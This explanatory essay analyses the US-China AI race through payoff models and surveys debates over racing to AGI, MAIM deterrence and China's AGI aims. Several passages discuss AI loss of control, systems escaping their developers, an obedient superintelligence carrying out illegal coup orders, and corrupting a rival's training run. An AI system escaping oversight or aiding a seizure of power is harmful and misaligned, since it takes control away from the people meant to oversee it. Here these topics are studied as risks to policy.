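Despite the title of their report, Abraham and colleagues don't claim that the AI race is always a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. That country receives a benefit A, and the other receives a benefit B from using the technology later. If both countries go at the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the danger of a hastily built AGI, such as loss of control or new weapons of mass destruction.

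A country whose rival is careful can expect 0.5A + 0.5B if it is careful too. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is therefore better when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the gain a country can expect from its better chance of coming first. If this gain is greater than the danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is greater, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, whose payoffs are ordered as in the stag hunt.

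If the rival is already accelerating, both countries suffer the harm c whether or not the first country accelerates too, so c no longer affects its decision and accelerating is always better. Even a country that is very worried about AGI will therefore race if it is sure that its rival is racing.

To see how much depends on c, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent. The gain from racing alone is then 0.25 × 80, or 20.

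| | No danger (c = 0) | Small danger (c = 10) | Large danger (c = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| One races alone | 80, 40 | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Both race | 60, 60 | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |
| Type of game | Zero-sum | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Abraham and colleagues assume there is always some danger, but setting c to zero shows what happens without it. The two countries' results then always add up to 120, so one can gain only at the other's expense, even though the country that comes second still gets 20. If AGI will arrive anyway and haste does no harm, its shared benefits give neither country a reason to slow down. In this model, an agreement is worthwhile because of the shared danger.

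Shared benefits still matter because they make being first less important. If B were 90 instead of 20, the gain from racing alone would fall from 20 to 2.5, and a much smaller danger would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The greater the danger, the less the countries need to trust each other. With these payoffs, care is the better choice when the probability that the rival will be careful is above 20/c, which is 2/3 when c is 30 and 1/5 when c is 100. So people who disagree about whether to trust China may really be disagreeing about how dangerous AGI is.

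The report also has a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI, earning smaller returns from AI in the meantime. When AGI is far away, these returns matter more than the final prize. Assuming the small danger in the table and that both countries stick to one strategy, a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round makes care worthwhile if it earns about 1.1 points more per round than being the only one to race. If the chance is 50 percent, care has to earn 10 points more. So an agreement would be easiest to keep while AGI still seems distant, and the temptation to break it would grow as AGI approached.

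A country might well earn less per round by being careful than by being the only one to race, since hurrying lets it sell new products sooner. Cooperation could still survive if each side threatened to race forever after the other cheated. This threat works when AGI is probably many rounds away and both sides earn more in the meantime from being careful together than from racing each other. Each side must also be able to notice cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

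They also assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, and they list this among the model's limits. Suppose instead that American officials think c is 10 and Chinese officials think it is 30. The American officials would then want to race whatever China did. The Chinese officials would prefer that both sides were careful, but they would race too if they knew what the Americans thought.

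*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. In Root's model, a government can get ahead by holding its rival back as well as by going faster, so a promise to be careful at home might not be enough.

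### Babic and Wong's stag hunt

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who teach philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, think AI competition "looks more like a stag hunt" than a race. They define a race as a contest over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither side can easily keep from the other. AI models seem to be the opposite. A company can refuse to serve foreign users, as OpenAI does, and one person's use of a DeepSeek model doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

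This argument is weaker than its conclusion. The fact that many people can use a model at once does not show that countries are in a stag hunt, which depends on what they gain by being careful or fast. For example, two armies could run copies of the same software, and it might still matter a great deal which had it first.

Their example of a race is also a different game, which game theorists call chicken. In the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, two teenagers drive towards a cliff, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is certain that the other won't swerve should swerve. People who want to race China recommend the opposite, that the United States should go faster because China won't slow down. Abraham and colleagues found that chicken could arise in their model only under unrealistic conditions, such as when careful development makes a country more likely to come first.

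Babic and Wong's description of the "stag" is more convincing. It includes commercial development that benefits the public in both countries, and preventing mistakes, such as a government overestimating a threat and escalating, or using AI recklessly in a conflict. If such mistakes would also badly harm the country that hurried, the stag hunt is a good model. If they would harm it less than it gained by getting ahead, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma and trust alone won't be enough.

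### Grace's case that racing can be a selfish mistake

In all of these games a country should race if it is sure its rival will. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions even this in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time. She wrote that in an ordinary arms race one party could at least in theory get ahead and win, but that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing could be the losing move.

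She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully. But one person worries that Bob might sprint and break the ice, and thinks it would be better to sprint first because he would be more careful than Bob.

Grace wrote that the game could change depending on, among other things, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. This makes a big difference in the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, though they say a different assumption would change the game. If each racer instead lowers both countries' payoffs by 30, the results are the same as in the column for a large danger, except that two racing countries get 0 each instead of 30. A careful country facing a racer still gets 10, so being careful is now better whatever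 the rival does, and a purely selfish government would be careful without any agreement or trust.

There is a good argument for racing if the first country to build AGI could stop everyone else from building a more dangerous one, because racing might then replace a reckless project with a safer one. If both projects go ahead anyway, the second only adds to the danger.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) responds to the objection that companies and governments are plainly racing and say so. It argues that people can race without having good reason to. If champions play chess very aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a bad one. Similarly, several cities might race to drag giant wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, but whether any of them should want a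 horse depends on what is inside.

The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and to dismiss coordination by claiming that their rivals will never slow down. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the racers' interest. If it isn't, a rival might stop once it understood the danger, so persuasion would be worth trying.

Grace says only that racing is "not clearly" good for the racer, and she does not claim to have proved it a mistake. How much danger would make it one depends on the value of coming first. She also notes that the people deciding whether to race may have different interests from everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters to the companies' researchers and investors. Speed could therefore be a good bet for a company and a bad one for its country.

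### The reply from relative power

Many defenders of racing would say that these games measure the wrong thing. Realist scholars argue that because no world government protects countries from each other, each has to care about how strong it is compared with its rivals. If AI made the American and Chinese economies each 10 percent richer, the military balance between the two countries might not change. If it made the United States 10 percent richer and China 20 percent richer, the Pentagon would have reason to worry, even though both countries had gained.

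Senior American officials often talk as if one country's gain in AI is the other's loss. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead. The historian Hal Brands writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", according to Amer Alnajar's review of a book Brands edited. Even Späth, whose subtitle is "The race that isn't one", calls the US-China contest "genuinely first-past-the-post". He thinks the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of the two dominates the world. He thinks other countries are in a different contest, since they can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the leading models.

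The reply is stronger than it may look, because if each government cares only about the difference between its own result and its rival's, the stag hunt becomes a zero-sum game. Each side gets 0 if both are careful (4 − 4 = 0) or if both race. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets −3. The prisoner's dilemma becomes zero-sum in the same way.

The reply matters for less extreme governments too. Suppose a government counts every point its rival gains as a loss of half a point to itself. In the stag hunt, it would then value joint care at 4 − 2 = 2, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2 − 1 = 1 and being left behind at −1.5. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, so speed is again the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, the change happens once a government counts each point its rival gains as a loss of more than a quarter of a point.

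An agreement would still be worth making, because in the example with half a point, both governments value joint care at 2 and a race at only 1. The agreement becomes worthless only if they care about nothing except the difference between them. So concern about relative power doesn't justify refusing to negotiate, though it is a good reason to insist on inspections.

The reply is also much stronger against arguments about shared benefits than against arguments about shared dangers. No real government cares only about relative power. A government that did would see no difference between both countries flourishing and both being destroyed, since neither would be ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union cared intensely about the balance of power during the Cold War, but they still agreed to limit nuclear weapons. RAND researchers studying how the race to AGI might lead to war concluded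 that some cooperation between the United States and China would probably help both avoid bad outcomes, though they expected it to require deliberate diplomacy.

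## Whether being first is worth the risk of racing

In the RAND model, a country facing a careful rival should race only if the increased chance of coming first outweighs the danger of rushing. People who want to race usually think the prize is enormous. Some critics reply that there is no lasting prize. Others accept that there may be one but think a race would destroy whatever the winner hoped to protect.

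### The case for getting there first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describing it as enough for "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct how AGI is supposed to give a country this advantage. AGI could do most or all human work, and large numbers of AGI systems working together could greatly speed up research and production. The country that controlled them would have a much stronger economy and better technology than its rivals, and could turn both into military superiority.

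A head start would matter most if AI systems did AI research. Each generation could then help build the next one sooner, in what Bostrom and others call an intelligence explosion. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. At an ordinary pace of progress, it has somewhat better software. But if its systems make ten years' worth of progress in those six months, its rival may face weapons a decade ahead of its own.

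Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to rule forever. He also argued that the danger of losing control was a reason to hurry. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He reasoned that a country well ahead can stop to make its systems safe while its rival catches up, but a country only weeks ahead won't dare to. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but one or two months would not. With a large enough lead, he thought, the United States could also oversee an international safety regime.

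The argument is that a country should hurry now so that it can go slowly later, when its systems are most dangerous. This is a better argument than critics of racing sometimes allow, because people who care about safety can accept it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention another reason for this order. Research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, may depend on having powerful systems to study and to help with the work. During a pause today, researchers might have only systems too weak to learn much from.

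Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, though he has since called for the industry to slow down. He recommended an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

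In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that such proposals give China and Russia good reason to fear for their own security. Few governments would want to be permanently on the losing side of a balance of power like that of 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

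Speed might also make war less likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, contains differing views on this. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do and what those rivals will tolerate. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Shortening this period would leave less time for mistakes. AGI itself might then help, for example by showing both sides how a blockade would affect the other's economy and how the other would probably respond.

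Kreps defends a race that is both open and fast. She assumes that governments can see roughly how much computing power their rivals use and how well their systems perform. She also expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so her fast race might seem slow to Aschenbrenner. Much of the benefit seems to come from openness, since a slow project that everyone could observe would also leave rivals little to guess about. But racing countries have a reason to hide their progress. Kreps herself compares openness to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that discloses its progress may suffer if the other does not. Her argument is therefore a good case for publishing test results, but it gives little support to a secret national project.

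### Whether there is a lasting prize

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that spreads it most widely, which may not be the country that invented it. In his account, these technologies make a whole economy more productive, but only over decades, as thousands of businesses learn to use them. This differs from a common view that a country rises by dominating the most advanced new industries and collecting the profits before others can copy them. Ding thinks how widely a technology spreads depends largely on how many ordinary engineers a country trains and how easily they can share what they know.

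One of his main cases is the competition between the great industrial powers from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the best chemists and dominated the most advanced science-based industry of the time. By 1913 its companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economy, not Germany as the common view would predict. American factories were by then producing about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Germany and Britain combined.

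Ding attributes much of this to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal parts so accurately that workers can swap one for another. American gunmakers used these tools early, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars took up the same methods because they had to cut metal in similar ways. American science was weaker than German science in these years, but the United States had many colleges that taught practical engineering, some funded with land that Congress granted in 1862. American engineers also agreed on common standards for basic things such as screw threads. A mechanic who had learned his trade in a rifle factory could therefore be useful in a bicycle factory.

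The case shows that a country can dominate a spectacular new industry and still be overtaken. It is less clear how much of the American success came from machine tools, since the United States also had a much larger population than Germany and abundant coal, iron and farmland. Ding's other cases help with this problem, but there have been only a few industrial revolutions to compare.

Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the same reasoning to armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

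A defender of racing could reply that AGI could help people adopt it. Unlike a lathe, it could rewrite a company's software, teach its staff and design its new factory. If so, adoption might take years instead of decades. This is probably the best answer to Ding, because his evidence comes entirely from technologies that people had to spread without such help.

But some of the delay has little to do with intelligence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for a swarm of drones. Someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, while people in different parts of the organisation want different things.

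Fearon's main argument is that a country would be foolish to invade a nuclear power, however good its drones were, if it could lose several of its own cities. To escape this danger, it would need to be able to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or have a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could provide either. Nobody can rehearse a first strike in realistic conditions, and many things would have to go right the first time. Even without AGI, the other side could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict. If missile defences became very good, it could hide small bombs in the attacker's cities in advance, bringing them in the way smugglers already bring in drugs.

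Fearon concludes that the prospect of a sudden military advantage isn't likely enough to justify an intense arms race. He also says that nobody can usefully define superintelligence, since by hypothesis we can't yet conceive of it, and he seems to treat this as a reason to discount the threat. Rendall and colleagues object that something hard to imagine, as viruses once were, isn't necessarily improbable. Their objection has some force, but it applies to defenders of racing too. If we know so little about superintelligence, we also don't know that it would let its owner win a nuclear war.

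### How long a lead would last

Even if superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, the first country to build it might not stay ahead long enough to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare AI progress to a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Unless a single step brings a sudden jump in power, the winner would need a large lead to dominate its rivals.

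Scharre and Trump both put the current American lead at about a year or less, which is short by this standard. But their estimates describe ordinary progress, so they don't establish how long a lead would last during an intelligence explosion, when a few months might matter far more.

A rival can also catch up by stealing. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that developers set during training, so a thief who copies the weights has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest would protect a company against the most determined operations by the best-equipped governments. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five within a few months. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, without breaking into anything.

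The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Despite its secrecy, spies passed important information to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years after the United States. American leaders never turned that lead into lasting dominance.

But a stolen model is not much use without chips. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in the RAND collection that other states will by default be close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run AI systems. A country that stole the weights of an AGI but could run only a tenth as many copies as the country it stole from would still be at a serious disadvantage. Export controls therefore matter more to the case for racing than the date when anyone first builds AGI, and an advantage in chips could outlast an advantage in software.

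There is also no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the progress is hidden in data, private code and computer clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could therefore both believe they were winning, which would make each more willing to risk a confrontation.

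Aschenbrenner's plan has a particular problem here, because a government has to know how large its lead is to use part of it for safety. Suppose American officials think they are twelve months ahead and stop for six months to test their systems. If they were only four months ahead, the pause puts them behind. Officials who understood this might never agree to stop, and then the lead would not have improved safety.

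### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They think a country would still have to get past three dangers to win: war with its rivals, loss of control over its own system, and the collapse of its own democracy.

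War is a danger because a government that expected to end up at its rival's mercy would have good reason to attack first. It could target data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race it.
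- The United States might keep its project secret, but foreign spies could watch its power use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
- China might believe it could win the race itself, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

The third point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety would also be long enough to frighten China into attacking. Better security doesn't solve this, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb it.

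Katzke and Futerman support their prediction with a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting their rivals directly. War games show what players do under the designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real governments. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear power over a computer project that looks harmless. They still think an attack is possible if it became obvious that a rival's AI was improving explosively. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, after all, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

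The danger of losing control of AI also grows with the advantage it would give. An AI system that could defeat any army could presumably defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage over others with nearly equal systems, so researchers would have little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control becomes both more likely and more harmful if the main premise of the case for racing is true, though they take no position on how likely it is in general.

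Finally, a system powerful enough to dominate other countries could also be used to seize power at home. A president or company chief who controlled superintelligence would have a much better chance of carrying out a coup, because a sufficiently obedient machine would follow illegal orders that soldiers could refuse. Developing such a system quickly and secretly would make it harder for Congress and the public to prevent a coup. Someone who fears Chinese rule more than a future American dictator could still prefer to race, but couldn't assume that an American victory would protect democracy.

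Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe dangers that perfect alignment wouldn't remove, such as misuse by whoever controls the AI, or people gradually handing over so many decisions to it that they can't take them back. Political agreements and new laws could help, but they take time, and faster computers don't speed them up much. They point out that much safety research consists of testing whether systems are dangerous, which is of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when a test goes badly.

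They sum up their case in payoff tables like those in the previous section. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think is how supporters of racing see the situation, and then change one number at a time. When only one country races, its payoff is listed first.

| | Supporters' view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about the prize | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
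| Neither races | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| One races alone | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that in the third version racing is "no longer the dominant strategy". This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. A country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

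Only the last change reverses the advice, by turning the game into a stag hunt. If we take the numbers literally, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise against, a government should then hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. So in these tables, the dangers of racing and the doubts about the prize aren't enough to justify holding back unless cooperation is also possible and worth a lot. The tables may understate the dangers, though, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and its payoff doesn't reflect that risk.

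Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, examine more closely whether a winner would do what Aschenbrenner wanted. The winner would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either persuade China to accept American safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

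Some critics suggest that a country worried about its rival's carelessness could share its safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons, because Soviet accidents would have endangered Americans too. An American method for keeping control of superintelligence would be worth sharing for the same reason, and sharing it wouldn't require a treaty.

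### Why the two objections do not simply add up

The two kinds of objection rest on premises that can't both be true. Ding and Fearon expect the effects of AI to be too gradual, or too easy to counter, for being first to bring a lasting military advantage. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on that advantage being real and sudden, because otherwise nobody would have much reason to start a war over it.

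A critic can still use the two objections as alternatives. If being first brings no lasting advantage, racing gains little, and if it does, racing is very dangerous. But this argument leaves out the cases in between. Suppose AI gave the leading country ten years of clear superiority in drones and cyberattacks, but no way to disarm a nuclear power. A government might find that well worth having, and its rival probably wouldn't start a nuclear war to prevent it. Many American officials seem to want something like this when they talk about keeping a lead, and neither objection is strong against that goal.

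Some of the dangers also don't depend on whether the prize exists. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought the United States was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack. So even if Fearon is right about the technology, the war that Katzke and Futerman warn about could still happen. Similarly, a system could escape its developers' control even if it could not win them a war.

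### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

If governments would attack a rival rather than let it dominate them, the threat of attack might keep any of them from trying to dominate the others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

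Under the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a country that made a bid for superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors think disabling a rival's project would be cheaper and more reliable for most governments than trying to win a race. They worry that officials who saw defeat as unacceptable might otherwise tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI.

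The proposal has the advantage of not relying on trust, because China wouldn't have to believe American promises if it could interrupt an American project itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves study because it could buy time for safety research and negotiations, but they are unsure whether anyone should adopt it.

One worry is that milder attacks on a rival's data centres, such as cyberattacks, may stop working. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. AI might also find and fix flaws in data centres' software, making them much harder to hack. Governments would then have only missiles left, and one that acted on a mistaken report about a rival's data centre could start a nuclear war.

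The threat also works only if everyone believes in it, and a government that doubts superintelligence is possible won't expect others to go to war over it. The disbelief behind Rendall and colleagues' point about science fiction therefore makes a preventive war less likely but also weakens this kind of deterrence. Mueller raises the related problem that a country may not be able to tell who sabotaged it, or to prove it, which makes it hard to threaten punishment.

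Even successful deterrence probably wouldn't last. As chips and training methods improve, developers may no longer need the huge data centres that are easy to find and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite several other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

### How much danger would be worth accepting

Katzke and Futerman admit that a danger to everyone isn't always a reason for a government to stop. They imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that thought Chinese domination was as bad as extinction would go ahead. It would change its mind if an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

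A slightly fuller example shows what the decision depends on. All the figures are invented. Let a win be worth 1 to a country, a rival's win 0, and a catastrophe that ruins both −1. If the country shows restraint, there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise it has an even chance of winning. The value of restraint is:

0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425

Now suppose that racing raises the country's chance of winning to 70 percent if there is no catastrophe, and call the chance of catastrophe c. The value of racing is 0.7(1 − c) − c, or 0.7 − 1.7c. This is greater than 0.425 only if c is below about 16 percent. The country should therefore accept up to about three times the original danger for this better chance of winning.

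Whether racing is worth the risk depends a good deal on v, the value placed on a rival's win. Racing is worth it when c is below (0.275 − 0.175v) / (1.7 + 0.3v).

| Value of a rival's win | Racing pays if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 1 (as good as winning) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0 | 16% |
| −0.5 | 23% |
| −1 (as bad as catastrophe) | 32% |

Someone who agrees with Ding or Fearon that coming second does little lasting harm belongs near the top of the table, where almost any extra danger is too much. Aschenbrenner, who feared permanent dictatorship, belongs near the bottom. Two people could both put the danger of racing at, say, 20 percent and still disagree about whether to race.

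The limit also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it means human extinction, many people would say it is far worse than a win is good. Setting the catastrophe's value at −10 instead of −1, with a rival's win back at 0, lowers the limit from 16 percent to about 7 percent.

In the example so far, the rival doesn't respond. If it speeds up too and brings the chance of winning back to 50 percent, racing adds danger without improving the country's odds. Racing is then worth 0.5 − 1.5c, which is better than restraint only if c is below 5 percent, so racing would have to be safer than restraint.

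The calculation changes if the rival will race regardless. Suppose that holding back would leave the country with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and, if catastrophe is avoided, only a 30 percent chance of winning, while racing would restore the even chance. Restraint then has an expected value of only about 0.1, and racing is the better choice as long as its chance of catastrophe stays below about 26 percent. Most defenders of racing think the United States is in this situation, so their case depends heavily on what China is trying to do.

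## Whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first

Many people who study Chinese policy think the Chinese government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and has shown little interest in reaching superintelligence first. American officials who want to race usually assume that China is racing too, which these analysts consider a mistake. If they are right, Chinese companies could still build very powerful systems, but the two governments would not be competing for the same thing.

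### The claim that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote one of the first papers on race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that became a book chapter in 2026, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China isn't trying to win the race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

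*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he sees little sign that China is pursuing such an advantage. He writes that the actual race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, gave some of their evidence in an article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step toward AGI but probably won't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that they want it. They hope instead that wider use of AI will help move the economy away from cheap exports. When Zhipu and DeepSeek released strong models in 2024, the government promoted the use of AI more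 vigorously, but it showed no sign of starting a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers give away models that a country trying to dominate the world would presumably keep to itself. However, Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China had warned its leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, in case someone pressed them for secrets or detained them as bargaining chips.

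The claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence first could be true even if Americans invented it. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon profits from fear of China whether or not the fear is justified. Testing the claim requires looking at what the Chinese themselves write, say and spend.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) presents this evidence as a debate between two invented characters: a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. They argue only about what China wants, not what it could achieve.

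### What the Chinese government has written

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Jeffrey Ding warned against reading too much into Chinese plans. He argued that the State Council's 2017 plan built on earlier technology plans and was not a single effort directed from the top. Companies and local governments were already pursuing AI for their own reasons. Ding also made a rough index of AI potential, based on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data. The scores are now badly out of date, but his point about the many separate actors in Chinese AI remains important.

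China's leaders have taken AI seriously for years. In October 2018, Xi chaired a study session on it for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). But the leadership did not mention AGI until spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". The Believer sees this call as a shift toward serious long-term ambitions for AGI.

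The phrase is ambiguous. *Tongyong* means roughly "for general use", so the phrase can also refer to any AI that does many kinds of task rather than just one, such as recognising faces. A chatbot that translates letters and plans holidays is general-purpose in this sense, even if it is far less capable than a person.

The Skeptic thinks the Politburo meant something like the chatbot. The Party often explains major announcements in its newspapers. A couple of months later, a writer in the *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then offered funding for general AI, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Its projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, about 1 percent of the 100,000 in a large American cluster.

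Local governments showed somewhat more interest. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI programmes, which the Believer cites as evidence of a change. Officials there discussed brain-inspired AI and systems that reason about causes, so they were thinking beyond chatbots. But they still emphasised uses like health care, city management and self-driving cars.

The national plans since then have mostly been about adoption. Transformer called the AI+ Initiative China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is meant to spread a technology through many industries. Its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems.

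The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, goes slightly further. In Transformer's translation, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". "Explore" is cautious, and the Chinese term is as ambiguous as it was in 2023. But the phrase is now in the country's main planning document, so officials who want to work on AGI can cite it when they ask for money.

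Senior Chinese figures have made conflicting statements about AI competition. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Around the same time, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, meant to avoid alarming the Americans. The same suspicion could apply to China's plan for the global governance of AI, which the foreign ministry published three days after Trump's action plan. *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025) contrasts the plan's tone with the American aim of "global dominance", but a government can easily adopt a friendly tone whatever its aims.

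Regulation is better evidence, because it can delay Chinese companies' products. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to open it to the public. The Skeptic concludes that the government is willing to slow AI down for the sake of control and social stability. This is convincing for public products, but the licences cover what companies may release, so they wouldn't necessarily slow down research inside a laboratory.

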